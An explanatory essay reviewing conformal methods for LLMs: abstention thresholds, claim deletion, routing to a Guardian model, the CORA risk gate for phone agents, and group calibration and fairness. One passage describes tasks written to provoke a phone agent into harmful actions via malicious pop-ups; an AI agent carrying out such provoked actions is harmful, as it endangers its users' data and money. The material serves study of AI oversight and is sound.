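A model that is wrong too often can still be useful if it abstains, meaning that it answers only the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to a person. A hospital might accept an LLM's risk score when the model is confident and ask a doctor to assess everyone else. The hospital then has to choose a confidence threshold, and LLM probabilities are too badly calibrated to be the only basis for it. Conformal methods choose the threshold from a calibration set, with a provable guarantee that holds however poor the model's confidence scores are. Poor scores only lead to more abstentions or vaguer answers.

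### Ninety-nine patients and one more

Conformal prediction, the older method, produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to list possible diagnoses for each patient, and wants the list to include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. For each patient, it calculates a score for how poorly the true diagnosis fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability the model gave that diagnosis. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. A new patient's list contains every diagnosis with a score at or below the cutoff.

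The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows that score yet. If the 100 patients are exchangeable and there are no ties, the score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the cutoff exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores, which has a 90% chance. In general, with $n$ calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.

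Even a model that knew no medicine would reach 90%, by listing nearly every diagnosis.

For a yes-or-no question, a list containing both answers amounts to an abstention. A 90% guarantee is easy to misread because it covers these abstentions as well as the single answers. Suppose 50 of 100 patients get both answers. Those lists always include the correct answer, so all ten permitted misses may fall on the other 50 patients. A doctor who sees only "no" may therefore be looking at an answer that is wrong 20% of the time.

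### From lists to losses

Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss with a known maximum, provided that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, give the rule that later work on LLMs also uses. Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on calibration example $i$ at threshold $\lambda$, and $B$ for the largest possible loss. The system uses the least strict threshold that satisfies

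$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha$$

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and a correct answer or an abstention counts as 0. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% target, the number of losses plus 1, divided by 100, must not exceed 0.10, so the threshold may produce at most 9 losses on the calibration set. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the new case is an error.

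This works because the real threshold is at least as strict as the one somebody would choose if they already knew the outcome of the new case. They would choose the least strict threshold with at most 10 losses among all 100 cases. This choice treats the 100 cases alike, so each has the same expected loss, which is at most 10%. The real threshold has at most 9 losses in the 99 known cases, and so at most 10 in all 100, which means it can't be less strict than theirs. A stricter threshold can't raise the loss on the new case, so the expected loss under the real threshold is also at most 10%.

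Under this rule, a 1% target requires at least 99 examples, and exactly 99 are enough only if none of them incurs a loss.

The 10% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. If many hospitals built diagnosis lists from 99 patients each, their miss rates would average about 10%, but a typical hospital's rate would differ from that average by about 3 percentage points. No hospital could tell from its 99 patients whether its own rate was above 10%, and the rate could be higher for some groups of patients than for the hospital as a whole.

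The 10% is also a share of all cases, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answers 20 of 100 cases and gets 10 wrong meets the target, though half its answers are wrong.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Free text has no fixed list of possible answers, so it needs a different approach. In conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, a program splits an LLM's answer into separate claims, an LLM rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and the program deletes the claims with low ratings. An answer counts as a loss if any false claim remains. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and offers an alternative.

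Suppose the calibration set consists of 99 biographies in which people have marked the false claims. To make a biography entirely true, the threshold has to be above the rating of its highest-rated false claim. The program lists that rating for each biography, or 0 if the biography has no false claims. A 10% target lets 9 biographies keep a false claim, so the program puts the threshold just above the 90th smallest rating in the list. If false claims often get high ratings, the threshold will be high too, and the program will delete many true claims.

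In extreme cases, the method deletes every claim. The empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, even though it is useless to the reader. Deletion also damages text whose parts depend on one another, such as a mathematical proof that loses a step. Asking an LLM to repair the gaps can introduce new false claims.

Emmenegger and colleagues keep each answer whole and choose among several. Their LLM writes 20 answers to a question. Another model rates each claim, assuming the earlier claims are true, and a program multiplies the ratings. An answer with three claims rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 scores about 0.65. The program discards answers that score below a threshold and picks one of the others at random. This is posterior sampling, because it approximates drawing from all the answers the LLM might write that meet the threshold.

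The draw also includes an option to abstain, which starts with a weight of 10%, while the 20 answers share the other 90% equally. If all 20 pass, the system abstains 10% of the time. If four pass, their combined weight is 18%, so the chance of abstaining is 10/28, or about 36%. If none pass, it always abstains.

A stricter threshold might remove a true answer and leave a false one, which would increase the loss. Calibration therefore takes an extra step, in which the method assigns each threshold the highest loss found at that threshold or any stricter one. This value never increases as the threshold gets stricter, which the proof requires. The guarantee holds for an answer drawn from the finite set, but for one drawn from everything the LLM might write, it holds only in the limit as the number of sampled answers grows.

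With Llama 3.3 70B, both methods met their targets on biographies, and posterior sampling preserved more of the answers to maths problems. Deletion left a large share of the solutions incomplete once the target for fully true answers reached 60%. Performance declined more gradually with posterior sampling, and its solutions were more often complete at higher targets.

Results for the biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4 judged their quality and, excluding abstentions, preferred the whole biographies to the edited ones. But it also preferred a heavily cut biography to "I don't know", so deletion did better on average once abstentions were included. When the system did give a biography, those from posterior sampling were slightly more likely to contain a false claim. GPT-5.4 also labelled the claims as true or false, so the guarantee limits only the falsehoods that GPT-5.4 recognises.

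### A helpful model and a cautious one

Abstaining helps only if someone or something else can handle the case. In Conformal Arbitrage, a "Primary" model scores the possible answers, and the system keeps every answer within a margin $\lambda$ of the top score. If only one answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, a "Guardian", which can be a more cautious model or a person, chooses among the remaining answers. For example, if two answers score 0.9 and 0.5, a margin of 0.3 keeps only the first, while a margin of 0.5 keeps both, so the Guardian chooses between them.

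The loss measures how much worse the best remaining answer is than the best answer overall, by the Guardian's standard. A wider margin keeps more answers, so it can't increase this loss. Conformal risk control then finds the narrowest margin that meets the limit.

Overman and Bayati tested safety on 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. Annotators had graded the harm in each reply from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness and was told to ignore safety. The limit applied to the average excess harm, which is the amount by which the chosen reply's harm grade exceeded the safer reply's.

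| Limit | Excess harm | Chose the more helpful reply | Sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1 alone) | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 35.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0.000 | 15.6% | 100% |

The average harm stayed within every limit, and the system was 1 to 4 percentage points more helpful than a comparable system that called the Guardian at random. But the Guardian in this test was a rule that used the annotators' grades to pick the less harmful reply, so it could never misjudge harm as a real model or person would. GPT-4.1 alone agreed with the annotators about which reply was more helpful only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so there wasn't much helpfulness to preserve.

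Another test used a Guardian that could be wrong. GPT-4.1 nano answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and passed doubtful ones to the full GPT-4.1, which cost about 19 times as much. Nano alone got 56% right, and GPT-4.1 got 83%. When accuracy was allowed to fall 10 percentage points below GPT-4.1's, the combination got 77% right at about two-thirds of GPT-4.1's cost. Random routing at the same cost scored 3 points lower. The guarantee limits only the drop from GPT-4.1's accuracy, so it doesn't cover the 17% of questions that GPT-4.1 itself gets wrong.

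### An agent that has to ask first

An agent that operates a phone can do harm with a single tap, for example by sending a private document to the wrong person. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to every action such an agent proposes. A model trained to score risk rates each action, given the user's goal and what is on the screen. The phone carries out actions that score at or below a threshold. For the others, a model called the Diagnostician decides whether to stop, reconsider or ask the user. In one example, the agent reached a one-tap purchase button in an app store, and the system asked the user to confirm.

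An action counts as a loss if it is harmful and the phone carries it out, so the cap limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% setting keeps harmful actions to 1% of "autonomous actions", but the rule doesn't guarantee that. If the phone carries out 20 of 100 proposed actions and one does harm, the rate is 1% of proposed actions but 5% of executed ones. Harm can also accumulate over a task. If each of 20 actions has an independent 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 18%.

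With a 5% limit, the system carried out 90.0% of the actions in a held-out set of 1,075, and the harmful ones it carried out made up 2.4% of the set. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same limit, set size and threshold, the figures were 93.3% and 5.7%, which means the system carried out 36 more actions, and 35 more harmful ones. Perhaps the Diagnostician let through actions that the risk score had stopped, which the theorem would not cover, but Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

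They also tested CORA on 150 tasks that people had written to provoke harm, with threats such as malicious pop-ups. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent, without it. But CORA carried out far more of the steps, 80% against 44%. The paper calls this share the "Goal Achievement Rate", although a step can be carried out without achieving the goal. Somebody who installs a safety system probably expects less harm, even if the system also carries out more steps. The tasks were deliberately different from the calibration data, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. On 150 ordinary tasks, CORA sent only 0.42% of steps to the Diagnostician.

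### How much a model has to decline

Users usually care about the error rate among the answers they get, and simple arithmetic limits how far abstention can lower it. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share of cases a model has to decline. Let $\mu$ be its error rate when it answers everything, $\alpha$ the target among answered cases, and $p$ the share it answers. If it meets the target, errors in answered cases make up at most $\alpha p$ of all cases. Errors in declined cases make up at most $1-p$, which happens if the model would have got every declined case wrong. Together these have to account for all the errors:

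$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p) \quad\text{so}\quad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A model that is wrong 24% of the time must therefore decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of cases to lower its error rate on the rest to 10%. It would get 240 of 1,000 cases wrong. If it declines 156 cases, all of them errors, 84 errors remain among 844 answers, which is just under 10%. This minimum applies however the system chooses which cases to decline.

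In practice a model has to decline more, because it can't pick out its errors perfectly. If only half of the declined cases would have been errors, it has to decline 350 of the 1,000, which leaves 65 errors among 650 answers. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, abstaining doesn't lower the error rate, and the model can meet the cap only by declining everything.

The formula is useful even before calibration. To cut GPT-5's error rate on the Adult income data from 17% to 5%, for example, a user would have to leave at least 12.6% of people without a prediction. Better models need to abstain less often. Kotte's 24% is the average error of Qwen2.5 72B at marking names in news stories, where partly correct answers count as partial errors. The 3B version averaged 42%, so it would have to decline at least 35.6% of the stories.

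### Few certificates, mostly for easy tasks

Kotte tested how often such a target is achievable, using six open models on eight datasets, with up to six measures of confidence and targets from 5% to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. The tasks were marking names, answering factual questions, answering exam questions and extracting data into structured records.

The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate among answered cases and stops as soon as the bound exceeds the target. It then uses the last threshold that passed. The hospital with 20 prompts had to divide its permitted chance of error by 20, but this procedure needs no such correction. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

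A method based on betting certified a threshold in 80 configurations, compared with 51 for Hoeffding's inequality and 72 for a bound that also uses the variance of the errors. In the betting method, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each case in turn that the model's error will be below the target. If the true error rate were above the target, the gambler would lose money on average, and the chance of ever reaching ten dollars would be at most 10%. Reaching ten dollars is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe. The betting method's advantage was largest when there was little calibration data.

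Even the best of the three methods failed in 636 of the 716 configurations. At a 10% target, almost all the successes came from extracting structured records, where the average error was 3%. On the other datasets, the average error was between 33% and 80%, and the confidence measures often did little to separate good answers from bad ones. When models marked names, for example, the gap between the most likely tokens was hardly better than chance. The best general measure was how often the model repeated its original answer in ten runs, which had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.82.

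Over five random splits of the data, only one of the 409 thresholds certified by betting broke its target on the test cases, though the splits overlapped and so were not independent tests. Ordinary thresholds tuned without a guarantee broke a 10% target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings and declined about 85% of cases. Kotte compares this with an average of 7.5% declined under the certified thresholds. The comparison favors the certified thresholds because their average leaves out all the hard configurations that failed.

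### Moving to new data

For those certificates, Kotte drew the calibration and test cases from the same dataset. In another experiment, Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and tested it on another, moving from news stories to social media posts or Wikipedia, and from trivia to questions that people had typed into Google. The error rate among answered cases exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the model answered almost none of the cases.

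Most of these failures were large. When Qwen2.5 7B moved from news to social media, for example, its average error among answered cases was 46%. Across the 16 transfers, the models' error rates without abstention were between 40% and 84%. By the formula, they had to decline at least a third of cases in the easiest transfer and at least 82% in the hardest. A stricter threshold could have achieved that, but the threshold stays fixed when the data change, and the original certificate doesn't show when it has stopped applying.

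### Adjusting the threshold in use

A system that finds out whether its answers were right can keep adjusting its threshold. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple way to do this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. Suppose a system answers whenever its confidence is at least $t$. After each case it makes the change

$$t_{\text{new}} = t + \gamma\,(e - \alpha)$$

where $e$ is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a correct answer or an abstention. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01 and a 10% target, each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009 and every other case lowers it by 0.001. The threshold holds steady only if one case in ten produces a wrong answer. Adding up the changes over $T$ cases gives

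$$\text{share of cases answered wrongly} = \alpha + \frac{t_T - t_0}{\gamma T}$$

Confidence can't exceed 1, so once the threshold passes 1, the system declines everything, makes no errors, and the threshold comes down again. The threshold therefore can't rise by much more than 1 in total, so after 10,000 cases the share of wrong answers is at most about 11%. This holds without exchangeability or any other assumption about the cases.

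However, the cap applies to the average over the whole period, so errors can pile up just after a change. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 takes at least 45 wrong answers. The rule also treats abstentions as harmless. If a model is wrong 80% of the time whatever its confidence, the rule can settle at letting it answer about one case in eight, and 80% of those answers would still be wrong. Wrong answers would then make up 10% of all cases, as intended, but the answers would be unreliable.

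Kotte tried online adjustment on the same 16 transfers, and it again missed the target on 14. But the rule printed in the paper has its sign reversed, so it lowers the threshold after an error and makes the system answer more often. Unless this is a misprint, both this experiment and the paper's more encouraging results on gradual shifts are poor evidence about online adjustment.

Even the correct rule can't react until outcomes arrive. If the outcome is measured over 90 days, a hospital that discharges 20 patients a day would score about 1,800 patients before it had complete results for the first day.

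Kotte also describes a more cautious monitor that also learns the outcomes of the cases it declines. It answers only after using the new data to certify a confidence threshold above which the error rate is below the target. It never exceeded the target on the 16 transfers, apparently because it could not certify any threshold on them. On data where the target was achievable, it answered 65% to 97% of cases.

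According to Kotte, a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires feedback on declined cases too, because a system that sees only the outcomes of its own answers must risk errors to learn. But the proof simply assumes that the system's first answer is wrong, which could also happen after it has watched declined cases for months. More feedback gives better evidence about recent cases, but this helps only if the next case resembles them.

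Whether this feedback is available depends on the use. A hospital can learn whether a patient died even if the model declined to give a score. A lender often can't learn whether an applicant would have repaid, because a loan officer may reject the applicant after the model abstains.

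## Can the guarantee hold for every group?

A cap on a model's average error rate does not guarantee that its error rate will stay under that cap for every group. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time for nine-tenths of a population and 50% of the time for everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, so it meets a 10% target. Out of 1,000 people, it gets 95 wrong, and 50 of those errors fall on the 100 people in the smaller group. If that group later grows to a fifth of all cases, the overall error rate rises to 14%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged.

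### A threshold for each group

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. A hospital that lists possible diagnoses could set one cutoff from past patients under 70 and another from those 70 or older. The usual conformal argument then works within each group. But each group needs enough data: if a group has fewer than nine past patients, the rule for a 90% target has to list every diagnosis.

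*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to delete false claims from LLM answers, with a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as one type of medical question. Several LLMs rate how likely each claim is to be true. A program sorts the claims from most to least likely and multiplies the ratings down the list, keeping claims until the product falls below the threshold. Ratings of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give products of 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims. Noh and colleagues prove that, within every group, the chance of keeping only true claims reaches the target. The thresholds for small groups are more cautious, so they delete more true claims.

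When bounds hold with 95% confidence, each extra group adds another chance that a bound is wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound by the number of groups, which makes every group harder to certify. To show an error rate below 10%, a single group needs at least 29 answered calibration questions without a mistake. With five groups, each needs 44, and with 200, each needs 79.

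The groups form a hierarchy, with all questions at the top, subjects below that, and difficulty levels within each subject. They are not demographic groups. The system tries the threshold of the most specific group first. If that group has no certified threshold, or the model's confidence falls below it, the system tries the next broader group. The broader threshold comes only from questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, since those tend to be harder.

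The fallback stops small groups from losing all their answers, but it weakens the guarantee for them. When a question is answered using a broader group's threshold, the bound covers only the average over that broader group's leftover questions. As with the original average, this one can meet the bound even when a minority is badly served.

### Safer, or just quieter?

Salem and colleagues ran their main tests on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions from school exams. The version they used has only one subject, so they grouped questions only by difficulty (easy, medium or hard), which they defined by the model's confidence. In one experiment, the calibration questions came equally from the three levels, but half of the test questions were hard. The table shows how often the error rate among answered questions exceeded the 10% target.

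| | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47% of trials | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

Separate thresholds still work when the mix of groups changes, because an error rate below 10% in every group is also below 10% in any combination of them. Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence exaggerated the problem for Qwen. When difficulty was defined by another model's confidence, the single threshold failed in 31% of Qwen's trials, but it then failed more often for the other two models, at 36% and 39%.

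The separate thresholds in the table used neither the hierarchy nor the correction for several groups. Salem and colleagues tested the full method on an unchanged mix of questions. It never exceeded the target in 500 trials with Qwen or Llama, while a single threshold exceeded it in 11% and 9% of trials, respectively. Zero out of 500 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. The full method also answered far fewer questions, with the share answered falling from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

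Any system makes fewer mistakes if it answers fewer questions, so the researchers also tuned a single threshold to answer the same share of questions as the hierarchy. The threshold protected the worst-off difficulty level about equally well in five of six comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions, not from treating the groups differently. The hierarchy's advantage is that it finds a safe level of caution by itself. The researchers could tune the single threshold only because they already knew how much the hierarchy had answered.

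On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time and ended up answering no questions. Llama answered some, but the error rate for its worst group exceeded the target by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

The proof also does not strictly cover the tested version, which reuses the same calibration data at every level of the hierarchy. A version that splits the data satisfies the theorem, but the share of ARC Challenge questions it answered was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points lower.

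### When people belong to several groups

Separate thresholds are simple if everyone belongs to exactly one group. But a patient can be a woman, over 70 and diabetic, and ten such yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations. A hospital with 300 labelled patients would have no data for most of those combinations. Multicalibration instead requires the scores to be approximately right within each group on a list, even if the groups overlap.

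Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled patients and gave 400 of them a 30% risk of death. The other scores are accurate.

| | Patients with a score of 30% | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Women over 70 | 100 | 50 |
| Women under 70 | 100 | 10 |
| Men over 70 | 100 | 40 |
| Men under 70 | 100 | 20 |

Of the 400 patients, 120 (30%) died, so the score is right overall. It is also right for women and for men, since 60 of 200 died in each group. But it is badly wrong for both age groups, because 45% of the older patients died and only 15% of the younger ones.

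Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, define the requirement as follows, where $R$ is the score and $Y=1$ is the outcome. For every group $g$ on the list,

$$\sum_{r} P(R=r \mid g)\,\big(P(Y=1 \mid R=r,\, g) - r\big)^2 < \frac{\alpha}{P(g)}$$

The left side is the average squared gap between scores and frequencies within the group. The right side is a tolerance $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the population, so the bound is looser for smaller groups. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, a group with half the population can have a typical gap of up to about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 32 points for a group with 1% of the population.

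The algorithm rounds the scores to a grid and then repeats one step. It searches every combination of a group and a score for the one where the scores contribute the most error, and shifts those scores to the observed frequency. Here it moves the older patients from 30% to 45% and then the younger ones from 30% to 15%. The first shift exposes an error that had been cancelling out. Among patients who now have a score of 45%, half of the women died but only 40% of the men. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, these gaps are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. With a smaller $\alpha$, it would correct them too.

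The process eventually ends, even though correcting one group's scores can undo the correction for an overlapping group, because every shift makes the scores more accurate. Suppose the chosen patients are a share $s$ of everyone and their scores are too low by $\Delta$ on average. Adding $\Delta$ to their scores changes one patient's squared error from $(Y-r)^2$ to $(Y-r-\Delta)^2$, a reduction of $2\Delta(Y-r)-\Delta^2$. The average of $Y-r$ among these patients is $\Delta$, so the average reduction is $\Delta^2$, and the squared error over the whole population falls by $s\Delta^2$. For the first shift in the example, that is 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045.

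As long as some group breaks the requirement, its values of $s\Delta^2$ add up to more than $\alpha$. They are spread over about $1/\alpha$ score levels, so the largest is at least about $\alpha^2$. The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so there can be only about $1/\alpha^2$ shifts. Rounding undoes some of the progress, which raises the proven limit to $4/\alpha^2$. When $\alpha$ is 0.001, the limit is four million shifts, but the example needed two.

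Multicalibration is unusual among fairness rules because it lowers the squared error on the data used to fit it, whereas demographic parity generally reduces accuracy. But it does not equalise error rates, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to the corrected scores.

The algorithm may start correcting noise. Even if the true death rate among women over 70 with a 45% score were exactly 45%, chance could easily produce 50 deaths in 100. Many combinations of group and score contain far fewer than 100 people, so chance can shift their observed death rates even more.

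### Multicalibrating a language model's confidence

Prompts to an LLM that answers general questions don't come with attributes such as age or sex, so Detommaso and colleagues had to create groups. They sorted similar prompts into clusters, or asked the LLM yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics. The starting score was the probability the LLM gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. They tested this with four open models on six sets of questions.

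The standard algorithm did fit noise. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its mean squared error on new cases was 0.305, compared with 0.204 for a basic method that ignored groups. The researchers then changed the algorithm to correct larger sets of cases, such as everything in a group with a score of at least 70%, and to stop when the error on separate validation data no longer fell. These changes reduced the error to 0.202, barely better than ignoring groups.

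Results by subject were similar. On law questions, calibrating by group reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 36 percentage points to 9, but a simple rescaling of all the scores, without groups, reduced it to 10. Groups helped more on security questions, where the gap was 15 points with them and 19 with the simple rescaling. Most of the benefit seems to have come from calibrating the scores at all, rather than from using groups.

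Groups mattered much more in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024), which does use demographic groups. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote biographies of 8,541 people. The researchers scored each claim, for example by how often it reappeared when the model wrote the biography again. They then grouped the people by single traits, such as sex, and by pairs of traits, which produced 77 overlapping groups.

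After ordinary calibration, Llama's scores had a typical gap of 1.5 percentage points over all claims, but 24 points in the worst group. Liu and Wu reduced the worst gap to 8 points by adding a term for each group to the logistic regression used for calibration. The patching algorithm had a worst gap of 12 points, compared with 28 for its ungrouped counterpart. The scores usually became more accurate overall as well.

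They had less success with conformal methods, which delete doubtful claims until everything left in the biography should be true. The ordinary versions hit their targets overall but missed them by up to about 10 percentage points when averaged across groups. Versions that took group membership into account came closer, but the improvement was smaller than for calibration. All these figures depend on a language model having correctly labelled which claims were true.

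The choice of groups can hide errors too. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines Qwen3 8B's answers to computer security questions. A predictor multicalibrated by topic gave some of these answers a 70% to 80% chance of being correct. It looked well calibrated on them, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its final answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the others. The average confidence was about 76% in both cases. The samples are small, with 53 answers in the more accurate group and, calculated from the reported percentages, 34 in the other.

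They therefore had an LLM answer questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used the replies to form more groups. On four benchmarks, adding these groups to the topics lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%. The reasoning only has to differ, on average, between answers the predictor overrates and answers it underrates, so it can help even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Because nobody trains the LLM on these scores, it isn't rewarded for disguising its reasoning.

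Both topic groups and reasoning groups need labelled examples from the kind of setting where the predictor will be used. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor built on trivia questions may fail on politics. Detommaso and colleagues exclude prompts written to cause errors.

### Which group is a score about?

The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within groups does not guarantee that a score of 30% means the same thing for everyone, whatever their group, though people often explain it that way. Her reason is that everyone belongs to many groups. For example, a woman of 75 might have a score of 30% in the hospital's original table. The risk is 30% among women, 45% among patients over 70, and 50% among women over 70. The scores are calibrated by sex, but that gives no reason to treat sex as the group that determines what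 this patient's score means.

This is the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. A person belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use. Researchers readily admit that group averages don't describe individuals exactly, but Hu objects that even saying "on average" assumes somebody has chosen the right group to average over.

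Only a predictor that never makes a mistake is calibrated for every possible group. If 30 of 100 patients with a score of 30% die, those 30 are themselves a group with a death rate of 100%. Hu argues that other group criteria have the same problem when people use them to make claims about fairness to individuals.

Calibration within groups is still worth having. A hospital that knows its scores are 15 points too low for older patients should correct them, whatever a probability ultimately means. The hospital can then say "among our patients over 70 with this score, 45% died", but that doesn't justify a doctor in telling the 75-year-old woman that her own chance of dying is 45%.

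### Why not a guarantee for each person?

Requiring 90% coverage for every individual record would avoid the need to choose groups, but exact coverage of this kind is impossible with a finite sample unless one makes further assumptions. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point this out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, citing proofs by Vovk and by Barber and colleagues.

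Suppose one patient in a million has a certain record. In one possible world all such patients have disease A, and in another they all have disease B, but the worlds are otherwise identical. A calibration set of 99 patients will almost certainly contain nobody with that record, so it will look the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for this record must list A about 90% of the time in the first world and B about 90% of the time in the second. Since the calibration data don't distinguish the worlds, the method must list both diseases that often in either world. The same argument applies to every other disease, so each one must appear on the list about 90% of the time, which makes the list nearly always useless.

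Assuming that similar patients have similar risks would let the hospital learn from near matches. But somebody would have to decide which patients count as similar, as individual fairness also requires, and a small sample can't confirm that the choice was right.

Ye and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. Their system has an LLM write several answers to a question and returns a list that should contain at least one correct answer. The threshold for getting onto the list depends on chosen features of the question, for example through a formula $a + bT + cT^2$, where $T$ measures difficulty. The guarantee holds on average over questions, under any nonnegative weighting given by a formula of the same kind. If the features say which groups a question belongs to, a weighting can single out one group, so the guarantee holds within each group, even when groups overlap. With only $T$ and $T^2$, the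 weights can make harder questions count for more, but they can't single out the hardest fifth.

The results reflect this difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the target was 95%. Coverage for the worst-served fifth of questions was 80% with a single threshold and 88% with the formula in $T$, still well short of the target. Returning only the top-ranked answer gave 87%, so the formula added little, even though its lists averaged 2.4 answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the chosen features also defined the two groups tested. There a more cautious version raised coverage in the worse-off group from 49% to 69%, against a target of 70%.

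### Equal coverage, unequal help

Even perfect coverage in each group doesn't guarantee fair decisions, because a long list of possible answers is less useful than a short one. Suppose two groups both have 90% coverage, but the lists contain two diagnoses for one group and six for the other. Doctors will get much more help with the first group.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, measured this help directly by comparing how often a decision-maker was right with and without a list. They then checked whether the improvement was the same for each group. If a list doubles the odds of a correct decision in one group and multiplies them by 1.5 in another, the first group benefits 33% more. An earlier experiment by Cresswell and colleagues did this with human volunteers. Liu and colleagues replaced the volunteers with LLMs to test more methods cheaply. The table shows how much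 more the most-helped group benefited than the least-helped one.

| | People, one threshold | People, separate thresholds | LLM, one threshold | LLM, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photo, by age | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise coverage made the benefits less equal in every row. The method needs longer lists where the model is less accurate, so the group the model already serves badly gets vaguer advice. The LLMs reproduced the direction of the human results but not their size, and for biographies they showed hardly any difference.

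The researchers used the LLMs to compare five conformal methods on these three tasks and on predicting income from census records, with race as the group. On all four tasks, the gap in benefit tended to be larger for methods with smaller gaps in coverage and smaller for methods with more equal list lengths. These are correlations over five methods per task, and Liu and colleagues leave it to later work to show that list length is the cause.

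Equal length is also a poor goal on its own, because a method can reach it by making everybody's list longer. A method that limits list length directly gave the most equal benefits for photos and biographies, but this was levelling down again, since its lists were longer on average and helped less. Liu and colleagues prefer to set separate thresholds for clusters of answers, such as occupations that are hard to recognise, and to use the same thresholds for all groups of people. That usually kept the benefits fairly equal without making the lists much less useful.

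For yes-or-no decisions, if list lengths differ between groups, so do abstention rates. A lender can guarantee 90% coverage to two groups and still send far more applicants from one of them to a loan officer. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't control the share of cases answered in each group. Whether applicants sent to a loan officer are worse off depends on how long they wait and how well the officer judges them, and the model's calibration set has no data on either.

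## Can a model be certified, and does any certificate cover the worst case?

Setting a threshold for each group still guarantees only an average within each group. A bank might want to promise more, for example that its model will never treat an application differently because of the applicant's race. An auditor could sample prompts and calculate a bound on how often the promise fails, but proving that it never fails requires covering every possible prompt, including ones nobody would think to test.

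### Sampling prompts that differ in one word

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, present a sampling method called LLMCert-B. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the group they name, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a man's job and a woman's job. A program adds the same randomly chosen text, called a prefix, to the start of each prompt. The LLM answers the prompts separately, and a bias detector compares the answers. The certificate is an interval for the probability that a random set gets unbiased answers:

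$$p = P_{S \sim \Delta}\big(D(L(S)) = 0\big)$$

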